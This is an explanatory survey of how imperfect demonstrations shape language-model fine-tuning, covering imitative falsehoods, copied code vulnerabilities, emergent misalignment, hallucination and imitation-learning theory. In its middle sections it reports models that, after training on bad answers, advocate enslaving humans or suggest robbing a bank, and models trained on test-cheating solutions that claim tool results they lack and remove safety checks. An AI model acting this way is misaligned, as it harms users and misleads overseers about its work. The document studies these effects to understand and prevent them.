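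A question about a popular misconception can itself prompt a model to repeat the misconception. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training data. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, though, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

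Larger models in the same family were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was that you smash a mirror, while the largest's was that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording pattern, so the question format was probably not the problem. But Lin and colleagues wrote more than half of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, so the 58% is weak evidence of how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use. These models had also learned from human text on the web, most of which people didn't write as demonstrations for an assistant.

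Code provides a clearer test because researchers can change the cue without changing the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, compared prompts containing sound example code with prompts containing subtle bugs, such as loops that ran one step too far. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results with sound and buggy examples was wider. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classes the effect of the buggy examples as "unwanted imitation" of the training data, where buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code.

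An alternative explanation is that strange input confused the model. The Codex report considers this unlikely, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code with similar mistakes. Confusion is harder to rule out in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), where success rates on one set of problems fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1% when the partial program contained a potential bug. The model had to write an ending that worked despite the bug, so an ending that would have been correct without the bug could still fail.

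Coding agents still follow bad examples. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. They removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. The tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. When that code was less secure, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower. In a more artificial test, agents wrote a new web application in a folder that already held unrelated ones. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 points compared with having no other applications there.

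Most of the agents' mistakes were not due to ignorance. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

But flaws of a kind that could not occur in the new application had little effect on its security. If the agents had been matching the general carelessness of a project's developers, those flaws should have mattered too. The agents seem instead to have used particular pieces of code as templates. Developers usually want new code to match existing code, so this copying may come from training on good demonstrations as much as from training on bad ones.

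### When bad answers on one subject affect the rest

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a case where flawed demonstrations caused damage beyond the original mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

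The controls suggest that the insecure code alone does not cause the broad misalignment. Training on secure code had no such effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiments, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. In the educational version, the user asked for vulnerable code for a security course, so the assistant was helping with a legitimate request. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says, a little more cautiously, that the broad misalignment "largely disappears" under this framing.

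Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong answers on eight other subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote the datasets, which had 6,000 requests per subject, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on the correct answers did not make the model misaligned.

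The rate of misaligned answers varies with the model and the data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and used another model to judge the answers. It judged between 17% and 35% of them misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields.

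More blatantly harmful data does not necessarily make the effect stronger. In experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found the most misalignment after training on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate was 13.9% for risky financial advice and only 6.4% for advice on extreme sports, which was the most explicitly harmful. Insecure code had almost no effect on this model.

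Models generalize less broadly from some bad demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 model-written solutions that cheated on programming tests, for example by altering the tests. The trained model scored zero on their main measure of misalignment, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that blocked its task.

### How many bad answers it takes

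In these experiments every answer in the harmful datasets was bad, unlike in most collections of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the proportion of bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were bad, but with insecure code it took 75%. The damage reached other subjects, but only above these thresholds, whereas a model that simply imitated the mixture would get worse only on the subject concerned, and in proportion to the share of bad answers.

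Mixing in ordinary data seems to weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was between 10% and 90% correct. Their graphs of moral alignment show noticeable harm in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and none in coding. This would make GPT-4o more robust than Wang and colleagues found. But Wang and colleagues' thresholds are the better guide, because this paper contradicts itself. Its abstract describes a dramatic loss of ability in the trained subject when 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, while its results section calls the loss insignificant.

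Data below those thresholds is not necessarily safe. Wang and colleagues detected an internal change associated with misalignment when only 5% of the data was bad, well below the share at which misaligned answers appeared in their tests. How the bad answers are distributed also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed number of them over more subjects increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it.

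### Learning what kind of author would write this

The leading explanation extends the example of careful and careless writers. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, including villains, satirists and con artists. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model write more like the kinds of author likely to give them, and it takes on their other traits too.

Suppose a malicious author is five times as likely as an ordinary one to add an unrequested security hole to a program. By Bayes' rule, each such program multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by five, and ten of them multiply the odds by almost ten million. If a teacher has asked for vulnerable code, both authors are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds barely change. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, and it needs far more than ten examples, but the comparison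 shows why the same code could have such different effects in the two experiments.

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates a model's internal activity into features. Among about 2.1 million features, they looked for those that became more active after training on bad answers, then strengthened or weakened each of these to see how behaviour changed. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

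Two further results support this. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. The reward was a single number, so the model could not have copied the persona from text written by a malicious author. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model without harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

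Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a simpler way to find a persona inside a model, called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between two averages of the model's internal activity, one over answers that show a trait and one over answers that do not. A program collects this activity starting from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the resulting direction to monitor the trait or to suppress it after fine-tuning has introduced it.

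If strengthening a feature produces bad behaviour, that feature can cause misalignment, but the full explanation is probably more complicated than a single evil character. In Wang and colleagues' tests, strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which other features controlled. None of the fine-tuned models behaved exactly like a model with one feature strengthened. Vetter and colleagues could induce misalignment with only 20% of the features they had selected as likely causes, and the size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict the strength of its effect.

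Researchers also disagree about whether the model merely switches persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. But the change is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had become misaligned through insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and afterward only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. These results are easier to explain if the helpful persona was still intact, though they don't rule out some lasting damage.

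### Bad answers written by people

Models wrote the data in all of these successful fine-tuning experiments. Vetter and colleagues say the same is true of every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. The human-written flaws in Maia's games, GPT-3's web text and Codex's code led to copied or prompt-dependent errors, a much narrower harm.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human data: 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 general questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content rules. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also produced a lot of incoherent text. Models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The toxic persona was not very active, and flawed human data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than good human data. When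 GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, incoherence and misalignment fell. The unfamiliar style of human text may therefore have done more damage than its mistakes.

Before fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, including unprompted recommendations of suicide. Fine-tuning it on harmless human datasets sometimes raised that rate, by as much as threefold, though mostly in areas where it already gave misaligned answers.

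Vetter and colleagues tried to produce the effect with much nastier human writing. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and abuse. When they trained models on these pages as answers, with model-written prompts and some tidying, at most 4.58% of a model's answers were misaligned, and the model that reached that figure was incoherent 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Trained on these, the same model, Gemma 3 27B, gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and stayed mostly coherent. With questions and answers based on random pages, the figure was 3.96%, so the content of the pages mattered as well as the form.

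Web pages make poor answers to questions, however, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of human authorship from that of the format. The intention behind the mistakes may matter more than either. The models that wrote the harmful datasets were told to give wrong answers, and they did so every time. Most people who write a bad proof or a vulnerable function are trying to get it right, and their work is more like a careless author's than a malicious one's. If the persona explanation is correct, honest human mistakes should rarely cause emergent misalignment, but answers that a person wrote to harm the user could well do so. The closest test would use harmful answers that people write in the format of an assistant's reply. Vetter and colleagues leave that test for future work.

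## When the demonstration is right but the model cannot follow it

A model trained on flawless demonstrations can still make mistakes. The demonstrator may state a fact that the model never learned, act on information missing from the prompt, or solve a problem in a way that the model is too limited to reproduce. The demonstrator may also avoid the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to, so the model has no examples of how to handle them.

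### Facts the model does not know

Suppose an expert answers a question about an obscure town by naming its county. If the town appeared often in the pre-training data, SFT strengthens an existing link between the town and its county. Otherwise, SFT can lower the loss only by raising the probability of a name that nothing else the model has learned supports. Researchers had long suspected that such examples train models to hallucinate, because the demonstrations sound equally confident whether or not the model has already learned the fact.

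Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed 36% of the facts as unknown because none of these answers was correct. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, and "maybe known" if it was right only some of the time.

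They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from pre-training. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had done clear damage. A simple formula fitted the results well:

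accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ dataset size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ dataset size)

Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered test accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. When all the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model was losing answers it had once given reliably.

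Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to questions about unknown facts with "I don't know", using a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, which is a better result wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

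Later studies disagree about the cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in smaller open models. Accuracy on well-known facts dropped about 15 points from its peak as the models learned new facts, but stayed stable when the training data contained only known ones. They then taught a model invented facts about places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random codes as names. A million facts about the realistically named places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about the coded places reduced it by at most 4. If the model had been learning to guess, both sets should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. They reduced the 15-point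 loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of a copy saved early in training.

But their test covers only facts that the model already knew well. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions the model could never answer, and the evidence on those questions suggests the opposite. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a 2024 finding that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

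Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested a remedy on 3,468 crowd-sourced conversations. They split each answer into claims, quizzed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the factual ones, and had another model rewrite the answers without the roughly 20% that Qwen could not reliably recall. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Training on the rewritten data raised the share of claims that passed a fact-check from 36.0% to 56.2%, but it also raised the number of refusals from 4 to 252 and halved the number of correct claims. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model saying less. Some of the rewritten answers were refusals, so the model had refusals to copy. Interference and learned guessing probably both occur and affect different questions.

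### Information missing from the prompt

Sometimes the model could have used the expert's information if the prompt had included it. Suppose customers write to a shop to ask about late parcels, 80% of which are delayed and 20% lost. A support agent looks up each parcel and always gives the right answer. The developer saves the questions and answers but not the tracking records. If c is what the record shows, the data contain the mixture

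π_H(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) π_H(y|x, c)

A perfect imitator answers "delayed" 80% of the time and "lost" 20% of the time, whatever has happened to the parcel. It is therefore right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), although the agents were always right. Asking for the tracking number would be better, but no agent in the data needed to ask.

A second problem appears when the conversation continues. In the training data, an agent who writes "lost" has checked, so the word is proof that the parcel is lost. When the model writes "lost" at random, it predicts what comes next as if an agent had looked the parcel up. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. An imitator without that knowledge picks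 a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its chance is one half.

Their explanation is causal. A hidden fact θ, such as the position of the prize, influences both the expert's action a and what happens afterwards. Someone watching the expert should therefore learn about θ from the action, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ|a) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ)

An action that the model chooses without knowing θ carries no information about θ. Ortega and colleagues write this as P(θ|do(a)) = P(θ), where "do" marks an action the model itself took. The model should still learn from the consequences of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

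The mistake can outweigh real evidence. Suppose the agents are right 95% of the time, and the model has guessed "lost". The customer replies with a detail that is three times as likely if the parcel is only delayed. The odds that the parcel is lost should fall from 1:4 to 1:12, a probability of about 8%. A model that counts its own guess as an agent's report multiplies those odds by 19 and puts the probability at 61%.

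Correcting this directly requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, and a log of conversations does not record them. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem disappears when the model can see θ, because treating its own actions as evidence about θ then makes no difference. The shop could therefore put the tracking record in the prompt, both in training and in use. It could also collect demonstrations from agents who see only what the model will see, and so have to ask for the tracking number.

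### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Even with all the relevant information, an imitator sometimes makes a mistake, which changes what it must respond to next. After writing a wrong line in a proof, the model must continue from a position a careful demonstrator would never reach. Pomerleau used an early fix for the same problem in driving, which was to train on shifted road images.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a worst-case bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations its demonstrator visits. If J is the total expected cost, then

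J(π) ≤ J(π_H) + T²ε

The bound has two factors of T because the imitator has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil every later step. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, an imitator that recovers immediately makes 0.1 mistakes on average, while one that never recovers goes wrong on an average of about 5 steps, within the bound of 10.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a first model on ordinary demonstrations, lets it act, and records the situations it gets into. The demonstrator then says what they would have done in each one. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the model and repeats the process. If a single wrong action lowers total performance by at most u when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the performance gap between the model and the demonstrator grows with uTε instead of T²ε.

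In a racing game, a controller trained on a person's steering kept falling off the track no matter how many ordinary laps it learned from, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger fixed this too. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method, but it cannot help when mistakes are irreversible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in error, even if it can question the expert.

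For language models, the theory is more encouraging. The older argument starts from the error per step and multiplies by T to bound the chance of at least one mistake, then by T again for the damage. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid the first multiplication. The SFT loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its steps, so minimising it fits the probability of whole sequences. The chance that model and demonstrator ever disagree is also the same whichever of them is acting, because they visit the same states until their first disagreement. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

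V(π_H) − V(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here V is the total expected reward, R is the range of possible totals, n is the number of demonstrated sequences, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the task matters only through R. If the developer gives each complete answer a single score between 0 and 1, R is 1 and longer answers need no extra demonstrations.

The result assumes that the demonstrator is realizable and that the model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. When the demonstrator's answers vary, as people's do, the shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. Length still does not matter if each answer gets a single score, but if every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors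 can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, such as a robot's steering angles.

### Experts the student cannot represent

Foster and colleagues' result leaves open what happens when no setting of the model's weights reproduces the demonstrator. In a June 2026 study of online imitation, Zhang and colleagues tested both this case and the case where the model can reproduce the demonstrator. They compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answers and an expert model supplies the probability it would have given each one. On-policy distillation minimises KL(π_θ || π_E), where π_θ is the student's policy and π_E is the expert's, while SFT minimises KL(π_E || π_θ).

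Zhang and colleagues improved a copy of the student with reinforcement learning to create an expert that the student could certainly represent. They tested this on two sets of mathematics problems and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On all three tasks, SFT on the expert's answers brought the student up to the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and no faster. If accumulating mistakes were SFT's main weakness, on-policy distillation should have done better, because it trains the student on its own mistakes.

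The researchers then replaced the expert with correct solutions for Countdown and with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which that model solves over 95%. After SFT, the 3-billion-parameter student now fell well short of its expert. In further tests it also did worse on unfamiliar Countdown problems and, after the GSM8K training, lost more of its earlier abilities.

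This comparison changes the expert's writing style as well as the student's ability to represent the expert, because a copy of the student writes like the student and DeepSeek does not. The Countdown solutions presumably gave only the finished expression, such as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) = 24, without the search that found it, so hidden context may explain part of that gap.

Zhang and colleagues' proof isolates the problem better. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The expert gives the first, which is correct, 99% of the time. One of the other two is also correct, and the expert gives it the remaining 1% of the time. The student can produce only the second or third answer. Every demonstration is right, but 99% of them show something the student cannot do. After 50 demonstrations, there is a 61% chance that the expert has never given the answer the student needs. In that case the student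 has to guess between its two answers, so its overall expected accuracy is about 70%, although it could have reached 100%. In general, the number of demonstrations required grows in proportion to C, the largest ratio of the best student policy's probability of giving an answer to the expert's probability of giving it. In this example C is 100.

A strong mathematician's one-line solution creates the same difficulty for a student model that needs ten lines to solve the problem. The mathematician could write out all ten lines but rarely does.

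On-policy distillation solves the three-answer problem almost immediately. The student tries the second answer, and the expert's probability for it, either 0.01 or 0, shows whether the expert would ever give that answer. This requires the student to already produce good answers occasionally, because the expert scores only what the student writes.

The expert's probabilities must also be a useful guide to quality. Zhang and colleagues split them into three parts:

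log π_E(y|x) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

The first part rises with the reward, h covers everything else the expert prefers, such as brevity, and b depends only on the prompt. Suppose the student comes within a margin m of the best possible score for agreeing with the expert, and h is at most d higher for its policy than for the best student policy. Then the student's reward is at most (m + d)/α below that of the best student policy. The loss is small if h is small, or if the student cannot act on the preferences in h. For example, an expert may prefer short solutions, but if the student needs long ones to be right, that preference will hardly distinguish between the student's good policies.

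They illustrate the condition with points on a plane, where any point in the upper half earns a reward of 1. The expert's points scatter around (−2, 2). A student that has to centre its points on the vertical axis settles at (0, 2) and earns 0.977 on average. A student that has to centre them on the rising diagonal through the origin settles at (0, 0), the closest it can get to the expert, and earns 0.5 on average. It would earn much more by moving up the diagonal, but that would take it further from the expert.

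The choice of expert matters in practice too. Zhang and colleagues separately distilled two 7-billion-parameter experts into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's score from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound on lost reward was also smaller for Skywork.

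People cannot serve as the expert in this method because they cannot say how likely they would have been to write a given answer. They can instead correct the model's own answers, as in DAgger, or compare them.

### Wrong reasoning that helps more than right reasoning

Flawed but familiar demonstrations might work better than correct ones that are too unfamiliar to learn from. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found cases where they did. They fine-tuned small models on correct solutions by people and on solutions by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, which they sorted by whether the final answer was right. They used GSM8K, Countdown, MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). The table gives each small model's highest test accuracy during training.

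| Task | Student | Human, correct | Model, correct | Model, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none available | 36% | 16% |

Training on the wrong solutions beat training on the human ones by a wide margin on GSM8K, but by only two points on MATH, which is ten of the 500 test problems. The human solutions are also a weak baseline on MATH, because Gemma-2-2B solved 17% of the problems without any fine-tuning when the prompt included four worked examples, and training on thousands of human solutions did not improve on that.

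A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten of the larger model's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these reached the right number of course combinations by counting some of them twice.

They then asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct ones. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. Gemma's initial loss was about the same for every mixture and much lower than for the human solutions, so all the mixtures were similarly familiar to it. Training on familiar but thoroughly wrong reasoning was worse than training on correct human reasoning. On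 Countdown, where a single wrong operation makes the result wrong, correct solutions also worked about twice as well as wrong ones from the same model.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the correctness of demonstrations mattered less. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and 22,222 of the solutions were right and 25,778 wrong. Student models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on the right ones. One student's accuracy on the problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Students also improved after training only on problems they could already solve. Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mostly learned to organise knowledge they already had into long, step-by-step reasoning.

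The two studies are compatible if most of the wrong solutions contained only local mistakes. A twenty-step solution with one mistake still demonstrates nineteen good steps. The wrong solutions probably also came more often from hard problems, which may have made them more instructive. None of this applies to single-fact answers, where a mistake leaves nothing useful to learn. Both studies also used small student models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

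Developers who already have correct human solutions may be able to make them more familiar to the model while keeping them correct. When Chandra and colleagues had the larger model reword the human MATH solutions without changing their content, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with the larger model's own correct solutions. They attribute the gain to familiarity, but their measure of how poorly the student model predicts a text fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. The rewording may also have made the steps easier to follow.

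## Estimating the ideal policy from demonstrators who err

A developer who accepts that π_H differs from π* may still have only demonstrations to learn from. Estimating π* from them requires extra information, such as a way to recognise good answers or an estimate of how reliable each demonstrator is. A more ambitious approach is to infer what the demonstrators were trying to achieve and train the model to achieve it better. Each of these methods replaces the assumption that demonstrators are optimal with a weaker one, and fails when that weaker assumption is false.

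### Keeping only the good answers

The simplest method is to throw away the bad demonstrations and run SFT on the rest. A well-known early example is LIMA (2023), short for "less is more for alignment", which fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite it as evidence that a small curated set can match sets orders of magnitude larger.

Filtering changes what SFT optimises. Ordinary SFT ignores reward, but Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and the filter keeps only the good ones. The model's value is then at least

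V(π_θ) ≥ E_H[ r(x, y) π_θ(y|x) / π_H(y|x) ]

because the right-hand side counts every good answer that people sometimes give. Any positive number z is at least 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

V(π_θ) ≥ E_H[ r(x, y) log π_θ(y|x) ] + (a term without θ)

The first term on the right is the SFT objective on the filtered data, so improving it raises a lower bound on the model's value. The idea is older than language-model fine-tuning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) used it as their title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

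The lower bound can be far below the true value where demonstrators rarely succeed. If they are right 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% on another, and both prompts are equally common, the first supplies nine-tenths of the filtered data. A model with limited capacity will therefore mostly learn what people already do well. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance weights, which correct for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the one being trained. Their method was competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms, and a model trained with it scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME.

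Filtered SFT still tends to perform worse than reinforcement learning. *Agent Q* (2024) reported this for text generation, particularly for reasoning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a reason: without negative examples, training tends to keep the model close to the source of its data, which limits progress until the developer collects new samples. Recent systems combine the two methods. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate computers with SFT on verified recordings of completed tasks. Each round adds new recordings and restarts from the same base model. It then uses reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

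### What a filter cannot supply

Programs can filter out incorrect code and wrong final answers to mathematics problems, but for most writing a person or another model has to judge which demonstrations are bad. Suppose 10% of demonstrations are bad, and the judge catches 80% of the bad ones while wrongly discarding 5% of the good ones. Only 2.3% of the remaining answers are bad. If the bad answers instead express a misconception that the judge shares, the judge catches none of them but still discards 5% of the good ones, so the bad share rises to 10.5%.

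Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use models that have already had alignment training to assess demonstrations. Their objective encourages the new model to give each demonstration a higher probability than those models do, so the older models' probabilities affect training. This outperformed SFT across several datasets and base models, and adding filtering improved the results further. But an existing model can give an answer low probability either because the answer is wrong or because it is better than what that model would write.

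*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes a related method that uses the model's own probabilities. An SFT update is equivalent to a reinforcement learning update that rewards only the demonstrated answer, with a reward of 1/π_θ(y|x). The reward is 2 for an answer with a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 for one with a probability of 0.001, so a careless answer that the model would almost never write can have the largest effect on training. The method therefore multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. The paper reports better results than standard SFT on mathematics, code and tasks that combine text with images. The change presumably also makes it harder to teach the model a fact to which it assigns a low probability.

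Even a perfect judge cannot help on a prompt that every demonstrator got wrong, because filtering leaves no answers to learn from. Scores also contain no information about how to repair a bad answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, replace scores with written comments in simulated driving and robotics tasks. For each recorded action, a program describes the progress so far, whether the action was good, and how to correct the movement. On eight tasks, training on both these comments and expert demonstrations beat methods that used scores or weights. However, the program generates its comments from rules about things like the distance to an object, so someone must already know what good behaviour looks like.

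### Estimating how reliable each person is

When nobody can judge the individual answers, a developer may still know who gave them. REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues introduced, uses only this information. It assumes that each annotator sometimes knows the answer and otherwise picks at random from K options:

P(label = y | x, annotator i) = β_i P_θ(y|x) + (1 − β_i)/K

Here P_θ(y|x) is the model's probability that y is correct, and β_i (unrelated to the β in DPO) is annotator i's skill. Training adjusts the model and all the β_i together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If every β_i is 1, this is ordinary SFT.

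The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated each annotator's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Later versions accounted for each item's difficulty or trained a classifier at the same time. In 2022, Beliaev and colleagues introduced the mixture of skill and random choice for people demonstrating sequences of actions. Ghiasvand and colleagues adapted it to language models.

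A label changes the model as much as it would in SFT, multiplied by a weight:

w = β_i P / ( β_i P + (1 − β_i)/K )

where P is the model's current probability for that label. By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the annotator knew the answer instead of guessing it. With four options:

| Annotator's skill β_i | Model's probability P | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
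| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

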